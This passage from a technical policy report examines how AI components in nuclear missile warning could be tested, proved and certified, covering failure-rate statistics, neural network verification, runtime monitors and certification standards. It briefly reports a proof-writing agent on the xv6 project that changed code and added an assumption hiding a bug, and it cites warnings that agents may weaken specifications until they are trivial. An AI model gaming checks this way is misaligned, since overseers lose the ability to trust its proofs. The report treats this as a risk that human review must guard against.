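Divided management, which GAO criticised in 1981, makes such interactions harder to find. The check that was missing in June 1980 would have compared messages leaving the communications segment with results from the main computer, which belonged to another segment. Each of the eight contractors could do its own work properly and still leave that gap. An AI-based system could divide responsibility further, among the company that trains a model, the contractor that connects it to the sensors and the officers who use it.

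### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants independent experts to look for such gaps before an accident exposes them. Its proposed fail-safe reviews would examine nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* includes use after a false warning of attack among these cases.

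The United States conducted an independent review of nuclear command and control in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an advisory committee on the subject. According to NTI, the government later acted on the opportunities the committee identified. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered another independent review, this time of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the system for warning of an attack and assessing it.

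NTI recommended that the reviewers have access to classified information, draw on scientists and private companies as well as government experts, and propose changes to policy and procedure as well as technology. That breadth would have mattered in 1980, because an audit of NORAD's software could not reveal a missing requirement and would not have covered SAC's orders. A committee with a broader remit could have asked what would happen if the line check sent a false count, and traced the effects through to the bomber crews.

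In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. She argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. AI may undermine all three. She also wants reviewers to look beyond command and control to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and other work that shapes how leaders interpret a warning. The false 2026 report about a Chinese ship came from that work, and a review limited to missile warning software would have missed it.

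These reviews have weaknesses. Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of a classified review, and a committee that only advises cannot make anyone fix what it finds. GAO's experience with the missing quarterly reports shows how easily follow-up can lapse. Reviews may also be too infrequent for AI. The next review was ordered about three decades after the Kirkpatrick review, but engineers might retrain a learned component every few months. The model a committee approved might no longer be in use when its report appeared, so its recommendations would also need to cover how the military should check each new version.

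## How much can be shown by testing and by proof

Before approving a new version of a learned component, evaluators can run it and count its failures, or try to prove that certain failures cannot happen. Testing works on any component but takes far too long to establish a very low failure rate. A proof can cover every possible input, but only for a property that someone has written down exactly.

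### Three thousand years without a false alarm

Suppose a system raises false high-level alarms at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, and each alarm is independent of the others. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*). If evaluators see none, they can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so

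*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

The target from the base-rate calculation is one false alarm per 1,000 years. To show that a system meets it, evaluators would need about 3,000 years of testing without a false alarm, or about 4,700 years in total if one occurred.

Engineers can save time by replaying archived sensor data through the new software. But 50 years of data without a false alarm would support an upper bound of 3/50 false alarms a year, or one every 17 years, which is 60 times the target rate.

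Good systems can fail such a test too. A system that averaged one false alarm per 1,000 years would have only a 5 per cent chance of going 3,000 years without one. A system with a tenth of that false alarm rate would pass about three times in four.

Missed launches are easier to test for because every launch is a trial. If a detector catches *n* launches in a row, the upper bound on its chance of missing one is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 launches would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. American satellites observe thousands of launches a year, so collecting that many might take only a year or so. But there has never been a mass nuclear attack, so *n* is zero for that case, and single launches cannot substitute for the missing trials.

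### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*T* rule applies to one frozen version of the software. If engineers retrain a model every three months, each version runs for a quarter of a year, and no false alarms in that time would support a bound no lower than 12 a year. They could replay the archive for each new version, provided they had not trained it on the same data. Once they use a false alarm from the archive to correct the model, the archive is no longer a fair test of the corrected model.

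The rule also requires alarms to be independent. The false counts of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 were not, because they all came from one multiplexer. Suppose a fault appears once every 30 years on average and causes three alarms each time, so that the average rate is one alarm every 10 years. The probability of 20 years without an alarm would be 14 per cent if the alarms were independent, but it is 51 per cent with this clustering. A quiet period is therefore weaker evidence of a low alarm rate than the rule suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method that does not assume independence and is guaranteed to be conservative.

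Finally, the test must match the operational profile, meaning the range and frequency of conditions the system meets in use. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm once in 2,000 years under ordinary conditions but once in 10 years under jamming, and jamming is present 1 per cent of the time. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015 per year,

or one in about 670 years. A test without jamming would suggest that the detector was twice as good as required, when it actually misses the target. Fifty years of archived data would contain no nuclear war, and older sensors would have recorded much of it.

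### Why more testing does not close the gap

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight may be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

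One false alarm per 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is roughly 1,100 times less demanding than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But 10,000 copies of a warning program running on the same sensor data would all give the same answers, so together they would add only one year of evidence per year.

Testing many sensors in parallel saves time only if the test uses more sensors than the warning network does. A network of 20 satellites collects 20 satellite-years of data each year. But if the whole network may raise only one false alarm per 1,000 years, each satellite may cause only one per 20,000 years. Showing that the satellites meet this limit would take 60,000 satellite-years of data, which the network would take 3,000 years to collect. With 200 satellites of the same type, watching different scenes, it would take 300 years.

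Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the progress engineers make as they fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Several different programs that vote on the answer could meet the target in theory if they failed independently. An experiment can show that programs don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's did, but no feasible experiment can confirm independence when joint errors are very rare. If joint errors occur once in 10 million hours, for example, testers who ran the programs for a century would probably see none. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they might overestimate the system's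 reliability by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Their objection was more about evidence than quality, because a program may be good enough even if no one can demonstrate that it is.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even their aircraft target would take only 1.3 years. Part of missile warning fits this description. At about 3,000 Missile Display Conferences a year, there would be 9 million events in 3,000 years, and a program that assessed ten events a second would finish them in about ten days. The main difficulty would be obtaining 9 million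 realistic events with known answers.

### Simulated years

A simulator could produce those events, but then evaluators would need evidence that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a detector gets through 3,000 simulated years without a false alarm, but the simulator leaves out a kind of sunlit cloud that would cause one every 100 years. The true rate would then be at least ten times the target of one per 1,000 years. To rule this out, engineers would have to show that everything missing from the simulator would cause less than one false alarm per 1,000 years, which is as hard to test as the original claim.

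Engineers should compare simulated scenes with real recordings, but this mostly checks common conditions. Rare conditions are the least likely to be in the recordings and the most likely to be missing from the simulator. If Oko's designers had built a simulator in 1982, they would have had little reason to include the reflections that probably fooled the system a year later.

Simulation is much better at finding failures. If the detector misclassifies a simulated cloud, engineers can check whether such a cloud is physically possible. If it is, that single case is enough to reveal a weakness.

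### Evidence from before the test

Evaluators usually know how engineers built a system and how similar ones performed, and Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with test results. But if evaluators start with an optimistic belief, their conclusion can depend more on that belief than on the tests.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. It builds on work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts with an expert's claim and the expert's confidence in it. Assessors specify only the beliefs that their evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the resulting starting distribution has to be a pessimistic reading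 of the evidence but need not match what the assessor believes.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a false alarm. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent of the probability belongs to a rate just above one per 1,000 years, because an unacceptable system of that kind is the hardest to expose. After *T* years without a false alarm, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the target is

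0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−*T*/1000)).

Fifty years of replayed data would raise a 90 per cent belief that there are no faults to only 90.4 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 750 years, a quarter of the original 3,000 but still impractical. Starting from 90 per cent might be reasonable for a short, carefully checked program, but it would be unreasonable for a learned detector that had already made mistakes in testing.

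*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes some related methods that carry evidence from one version to the next by assuming that the change was an improvement. After a model is retrained, evaluators would have to show that it had improved before using these methods, because a model can lose some abilities while its overall accuracy rises. The same paper describes staged deployment, in which operators begin with limited use and extend it as evidence accumulates. A military could begin by running a detector alongside the existing system without letting it affect any alert, though each year of operation would still provide only a year of evidence.

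A more promising approach for warning systems pairs a very reliable channel with a second channel that may have no faults at all. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, develops this idea. The approach does not require measuring how closely the two channels' failures are related. If the second channel has no faults, the two can never fail together. Suppose a learned detector raises a false alarm once in 10 years, and the second channel has at most a 1 per cent chance of containing any fault. If the system raises an alarm only when both channels agree, the expected rate of false alarms is at most 0.1 × 0.01 a year, or one per 1,000 years.

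"Faultless" here means that the second channel would never confirm a false attack, whatever the cause. A flawless check on where data came from would stop the channel from confirming a false alarm caused by leaked exercise data, but not one caused by sunlight reflecting off a cloud. Even for the causes this check covers, the 1 per cent figure needs support, and a proof can provide some of it.

### Proving ordinary software correct

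Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input. For example, a check like the one NORAD added after June 1980 might receive the main computer's missile count *r* and an outgoing count *m*, and send *m* only if *m* = *r*. The property to prove is that every count it sends equals *r*. If the counts are equal, it sends *m*, which is *r*; if they differ, it sends nothing. This proof covers every possible pair of counts without testing any of them.

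Real programs need thousands of such steps, so engineers write them in a form that another program, a proof checker, can verify. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), all the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof that it matches a formal specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

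Every proof depends on assumptions. The proof about the missile counts assumes that *r* is correct and that the hardware works as described. A bad chip further down the line could still change a 0 into a 2. The software around the proved program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The inputs exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime.

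### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the processor model that the proof relied on.

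If both researchers worked on the project throughout, it took a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The two projects proved different things about different systems, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much labor the agents saved. The MIT researchers also supplied expertise that the agents lacked. They designed the overall plan and many of the abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

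Other results suggest that the savings are real but uneven:

- *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about packing spheres.
- Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27.
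- Tweag (2026), a software company, describes maintenance as one of the biggest costs of formal proof, because a small change to a program can affect many proofs. AI can help with these repairs, which matters for warning software that engineers keep updating.

Verifying an entire warning system is still a much larger task. The verified xv6 kernel compiles to 8,725 machine instructions, while GAO counted more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's 427M. But engineers could verify small, critical parts, such as the code that checks outgoing messages or keeps test data off live displays.

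Engineers would also have to choose the right property to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem limits what the system may output but does not guarantee any output. A warning program that never sent anything would satisfy a similar theorem against false alarms but miss every attack. They would need a second proof that a valid warning always gets through within a set time.

A proof checker rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it, but it cannot detect that someone has asked for the wrong property. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that an agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial, or add an unproved assumption. One of the agents working on xv6 did something similar when it changed the code and added an assumption that hid a bug it had not noticed. People therefore still have to review the specification and the assumptions, although Ye and colleagues found errors in their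 own specifications or reference code that human review had missed.

A proof checker can reject a coding agent's faulty proof long before the program enters service, and the agent need not be involved once the program is running. But a learned detector inside the warning chain makes a new judgement about every event, with no proof checker to reject the wrong ones. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that we should use AI to write verified code rather than assume that the neural networks themselves must be deployed. This advice is practical today for message checks and data routing, but for recognising missiles the difficulty is writing the specification.

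### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can prove some properties of a trained network itself. They set a range for each input and state a property that the output must have for every input within those ranges. A solver then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample.

The toy launch detector reports a launch when *z* = 0.08*I* + 1.5*m* − 7 is above zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that it never reports a spot with brightness *I* between 0 and 60 and movement *m* between 0 and 1. Both weights are positive, so the highest score comes at the top of both ranges:

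0.08 × 60 + 1.5 × 1 − 7 = −0.7.

This is below zero, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If *I* could reach 90 and *m* only 0.1, the highest score would be 0.35, and that combination would be a counterexample.

Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, which makes the bounds harder to calculate. Take two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1. Each can reach 1, so bounding them separately shows only that *a* + *b* is at most 2. If the solver splits the range at zero, one unit always outputs zero in each half, so *a* + *b* is at most 1. Every split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good solvers eliminate most of them in large groups.

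The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have tested solvers on 45 small networks built for it, each with 300 units. Five inputs describe the situation of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advice, such as a turn. One property the solvers check is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this property exactly because the inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed.

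Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results on these networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The results cover 186 combinations of a network and a property. Early solvers took from seconds to days on each, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

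| Task in the 2026 competition | Size of network | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice across ranges of positions and speeds | 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 settled |
| Image label unaffected by small pixel changes | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 proved |
| The same, for small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 proved |
| Image label unaffected by tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | 99 of 100 settled |

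Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of the properties checked for it allowed only one pixel to change. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but its penalties for ten answers on other tasks are a reason for caution about that result. The team that proposed the transformer set, which also built the winning tool, notes that the set may not expose unsound tools.

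Verification tools also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers when they run networks. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate checker can verify. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, another example of AI helping to check software without being part of it.

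### No specification for a missile plume

Unlike the ACAS Xu property, "this image contains a missile plume" has no known formula. A small infrared image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 65,536 brightness values, and the formula would have to identify which lists show a plume. If engineers had such a formula, they could program it directly and would not need to train a network.

Researchers usually prove something narrower, that the network's answer for an image with a known label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and proved stable. For one network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, ordinary accuracy was 83.5 per cent and certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained and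 tested with changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

These proofs are useful against small disturbances, but they cover only images close to those engineers already have. A new cloud or a missile in a different position will change many pixels by much more than 8 levels. Even the properties about camera movement cover shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

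A simulator can make the property easier to state. Some networks in the competition combine a generator, which produces an image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, with a second network that estimates the distance from the image. A solver can check the estimate across ranges of only five inputs. Engineers could do something similar with a missile's altitude, the angle of the sun and the thickness of the cloud. The proof would cover every image the generator could produce within those ranges, but not real scenes it couldn't reproduce.

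Proof is more useful after the image has been reduced to a few meaningful numbers. The fused model described earlier scores infrared evidence *S* and radar evidence *R* from 0 to 10 and reports an attack when 0.9*S* + 0.6*R* − 6 is above zero. Commanders might require that it never report an attack when *R* is below 1. A solver would find a counterexample, since *S* = 10 and *R* = 0 make the total 3. Engineers would then know before the model entered service that the infrared sensor alone could trigger a report, although they could not prove that the infrared score of 10 was right.

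### Monitors that run alongside the model

A runtime monitor checks a component while it is in use. One type flags inputs unlike the training data. Like any detector, it can raise false alarms or miss inputs it should flag.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor scores how unusual each event is. Scores for familiar events follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those for unfamiliar events follow one centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 3,000 familiar events a year, the results would be:

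| Threshold | Familiar events flagged | Unfamiliar events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 150 per year | 9% |
| 2.33 | 30 per year | 25% |
| 3.09 | 3 per year | 54% |

Officers who already handle thousands of routine conferences could probably examine 150 extra events a year, so the lowest threshold might be acceptable. But if the monitor checked every image from a satellite that scanned every ten seconds, it would flag about 430 images a day at the same threshold.

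Real monitors can do worse. The spacecraft fault detector that Alcarria and colleagues tested missed more than half of the anomalies on one mission. They tested it on equipment readings, so the result does not predict how well a monitor would recognise an unfamiliar infrared scene. No test can fully show this, because evaluators can try only the kinds of unfamiliar input they have thought of.

Some dangerous inputs would look familiar. If engineers trained a model on simulated attacks, a leaked exercise from the same simulator would look normal to the model's monitor. An adversary could also design a decoy to resemble the training data.

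The other type of monitor enforces a written rule, such as blocking any attack report from the fused model unless the radar score is at least 1. Because this monitor is a short program, engineers can prove that it follows its rule whatever the model does. The rule would stop a false alarm caused by sunlight on a cloud, as long as the radar detected nothing. It would also delay a true report from the satellites for the few minutes before a radar could detect the missile. To avoid that delay, the monitor could pass the report on at once, labeled as supported by only one sensor.

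## What existing certification standards demand

Certification standards require two kinds of evidence. Process-based evidence records how engineers built and checked a system, for example by linking each requirement to a test. Outcome-based evidence records how the system performs, for example how many false reports it released in a year. Standards for critical software rely mainly on process, because nobody can run a program long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. The public American rules for nuclear weapons do not cover missile warning systems.

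### Nuclear weapon rules that stop short of warning

US Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), sets the department's top-level rules for nuclear weapon "surety", the military's word for safety, security and control. Four standards require measures to prevent unauthorised access, inadvertent use, deliberate unauthorised use, and a nuclear explosion in an accident. The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, which does not imply absolute assurance.

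*DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Pentagon's announcement, says the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The December 2024 edition of the instruction extends the fourth standard to unauthorised actions by digital means. It defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, along with the supporting equipment, facilities, procedures and people. That definition doesn't cover satellites and radars that watch for another country's missiles. The instruction refers to a classified directive for the safety of nuclear command and control.

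The Air Force applies these rules through its *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, mostly to update references and tracking tools. The programme covers anything that handles, maintains or operates nuclear weapons. A new item needs design certification, which covers its safety and compatibility with the weapon. It also needs operational certification, which requires a unit to train its people, screen them for reliability and pass an inspection.

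The Air Force has a separate manual for nuclear weapon systems software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), which it amended in August 2022. A newer edition may have replaced it. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts met to rewrite the manual and that the Air Force expected to publish the result in 2025.

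The 2022 text protects "critical signals", such as commands to arm a weapon, launch it or make it safe. It traces each signal from "human intent", meaning an authorised person's action, to its effect on the weapon. A missile warning comes before human intent, so if a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the order would be genuine and software that carried it out would comply with the manual. The manual exempts aircraft mission planning software for a similar reason, because the operator establishes intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. In both cases, the manual relies on a person to catch bad information before acting on it.

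Warning systems have separate rules, and most of them are not public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists warning radars among the elements of nuclear command, control and communications. The 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed makes the command's J65 office responsible for certifying satellite data for warning. It also refers to boards that control changes to the system's design and procedures. The instruction may no longer be in force, and Hayes's analysis does not include the standards that J65 applied.

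Much of the released text of the 2011 instruction sets outcome-based standards. Analysts score performance in regional missile warning on ten measures, but the released copy omits them. The instruction also defines errors that crews must avoid. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a missed missile is a "mission failure".

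Under a second Strategic Command instruction, the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The command can measure this "always" side by sending test messages and counting how many crews respond correctly. It can't measure the false alarm rate through exercises, because false alarms come from conditions that nobody planned.

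The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) also called for frequent technical tests of nuclear command and control, and for improvements based on "proven technology". The latter would favour an established radar program over a newly trained network, but the published passage gives no criterion for when a technology is proven.

### How the Air Force checks weapon software

The Air Force manual shows how much scrutiny the US military expects when software can affect a nuclear weapon. For the most critical programs, the developer and the verification team must belong to different companies or separate government organisations. The developer must wait at least three years before assigning a former member of the verification team to the same program. The verifiers look for sabotage as well as mistakes. They rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the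 developer delivered.

The verifiers must also hide their test procedures from the developer, and even their defect reports should not show which test found the problem. This rule suits learned components well because a test set is fair only if nobody has trained the model on it.

Other requirements fit neural networks poorly. The manual says that source code, even when a computer generates it, should be "intelligible and easily audited". It treats data files as software if they affect a weapon system's actions, so a network's weights would probably count too. Nobody can audit millions of weights the way they audit lines of code. The manual also bans software that modifies itself. A network with fixed weights could comply, but one that kept learning in service probably would not. Because only certified configurations may enter service, each retrained version would need approval.

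The manual's requirements also depend on the weapon system having a safe state. When software detects a serious fault, it must stop critical signals and make the weapon safe. The manual treats a failure to pass on an arming order as a problem of reliability, not safety. A warning system has no equally safe way to fail, because if it stops reporting during an attack, the president may get no warning.

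### Aircraft and industrial software

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. Developers assign the software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, and level E has none. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any level.

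Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Level C requires tests that run every statement. Level B also requires each decision to come out both true and false. For level A, tests must also show that every condition within a decision can change that decision's result on its own.

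The written launch rule from earlier reports a launch when brightness *I* is above 50 and movement *m* is above 2. It needs three tests at level A.

| *I* | *m* | Result the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | Launch |
| 60 | 1 | No launch |
| 45 | 3 | No launch |

Comparing the top two rows shows the effect of movement, and comparing the top and bottom rows shows the effect of brightness. The bottom row has the same values as the missile behind thin cloud. The program passes this test by failing to detect the missile, because the expected result comes from the requirement, which is wrong.

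Testers learn even less about a trained network from coverage. The toy detector makes one comparison, between its score and a threshold, so one event on each side of the threshold is enough for full coverage at level A. A large network can repeat the same few lines of code millions of times, and a single image may run every line. Testers could reach 100 per cent coverage without learning whether the network can distinguish a missile from sunlight.

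IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and many industries have adapted it. Its second edition dates from 2010. It begins with an analysis of hazards, from which engineers derive a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For systems that work continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
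| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The target of one false alarm per 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, falls in level 2, just short of level 3. Missed attacks would need a separate target, based on the chance that the system fails when an attack comes. At level 4, a system that is rarely called on may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

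Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from records of worn-out parts. For software, IEC 61508 instead recommends techniques for each safety integrity level, so the evidence is again mostly about the development process. The more serious the risk, the more independent the assessor must be, up to a separate organisation. The standard advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. This advice concerns software that repairs or works around faults, not a network that classifies images, although some people read it as a ban on AI.

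### What replaces line-by-line tracing

Several newer documents are meant to fill the gap for learned components, but they differ in standing. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in late 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024 and opened a consultation on more formal provisions in November 2025. The International Organization for Standardization issued ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement among members than a full international standard.

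These documents keep much of the older process. Engineers still start with requirements for the whole system, and ordinary software standards still apply to the code that runs the network. The main change is in the middle of the process, where engineers trace requirements to data instead of to lines of code.

For the toy detector, engineers might start with a requirement not to report motionless glints. From this they would derive a data requirement, such as 500 recorded glints for each range of sun angles, and take equal care over how people labelled them. A reviewer could then trace the requirement to the recordings and to the test results for glints, but not to a particular weight in the detector. The 500 glints might also all come from the same few clouds.

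| Practice for written software | Replacement for learned components | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to code | Trace it to training and test data | The network may learn an accidental pattern in the data |
| Test the limits of each input | Define the operating domain and test across it | Dangerous conditions that nobody listed |
| Measure how much code the tests run | Measure how well the data cover the domain | Rare combinations of ordinary conditions |
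| Compare results with the specification | Test generalisation on data kept out of training | Changes after the test data were collected |

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which engineers claim that the component works. For an infrared detector, these conditions might include the position of the sun, the type of cloud and the age of the sensor. A monitor can warn operators when conditions fall outside the domain. This offers limited protection in missile warning, because an attack could itself create such conditions, and operators cannot wait for them to improve before using the detector.

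Generalisation means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. EASA's guidance asks developers to provide evidence of it, including mathematical bounds. One simple bound applies when a model's error rate on *n* new test events is known. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√[ln(1/0.05) / 2*n*].

For 3,000 events, this bound is about 2.2 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.1 points, testers would need about 1.5 million events. The 3/*n* rule gives a tighter bound, but only if the model makes no errors in the test. Both bounds hold only if the test events match the operational profile.

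ISO/PAS 8800 also builds on an older road vehicle standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera that works as designed may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. In ISO 21448's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition. The standard requires engineers to search for such conditions, test the ones they know about, and look for evidence that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. DO-178C's software objectives do not include a comparable search.

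Civil nuclear regulators have not gone as far. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators set out principles they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. Under these principles, operators should compare an AI system with existing standards, identify where those standards don't fit, and manage the remaining risk in other ways. They should also use the simplest suitable technology and never rely on a single layer of defence. The regulators accept that some failures could be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

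Existing certification standards sort AI systems by how much a failure matters and how much autonomy the AI has. If a failure could seriously affect safety, they distinguish systems whose output people can check before acting on it from those where a check may take too long. A missile warning classifier could belong to either group, because people might have time to check its output in an attack with land-based missiles but not in an attack with submarine-launched ones.

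The three regulators also warn about indirect effects. In their example, a power plant does less turbine maintenance on an AI's advice, and the turbine then shuts down more often, which puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. In a warning centre, software that filtered out most routine events might similarly leave crews with less practice at recognising harmless ones.

### Rules for military AI

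The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, including against adversaries who try to defeat the system, and for new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a classifier that only reports launches, though its requirements would suit missile warning well.

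In December 2024, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who independently reviews tests of major systems, issued Manual 5000.101 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual is not limited to weapons, so it could apply to a warning system under that office's oversight. It covers realistic operational testing, including how people use the system, and continued evaluation as the AI changes. It gives guidance on gathering evidence but sets no acceptable rate of false alarms.

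The capacity to do this testing has since shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Under the surety instruction, the same office reports on tests of how well nuclear command and control systems would survive in combat. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. It called for the department to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Neither measure was specifically about missile warning, but many rules for nuclear software are departmental policy, not law, so their force depends partly on how officials use waivers.

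### The standards applied to the false alarms

None of these standards was in force at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 or at Serpukhov-15 in 1983, and some would not have covered warning systems anyway. Applying their clauses to the three best-known false alarms still gives a rough idea of which failures each approach can detect.

| Standard | November 1979: simulated attack on live displays | June 1980: false missile counts | September 1983: probably sunlight on clouds |
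|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force manual | Probably caught | Caught, if the code protected the whole path | Probably passed |
| DO-178C | Probably passed | Possibly caught | Passed |
| IEC 61508 | Probably caught | Caught | Probably passed |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Probably passed | Probably passed | Possibly caught |
| Counts of false reports | Passed | Possibly caught after 28 May | Passed, unless earlier alarms had revealed the problem |

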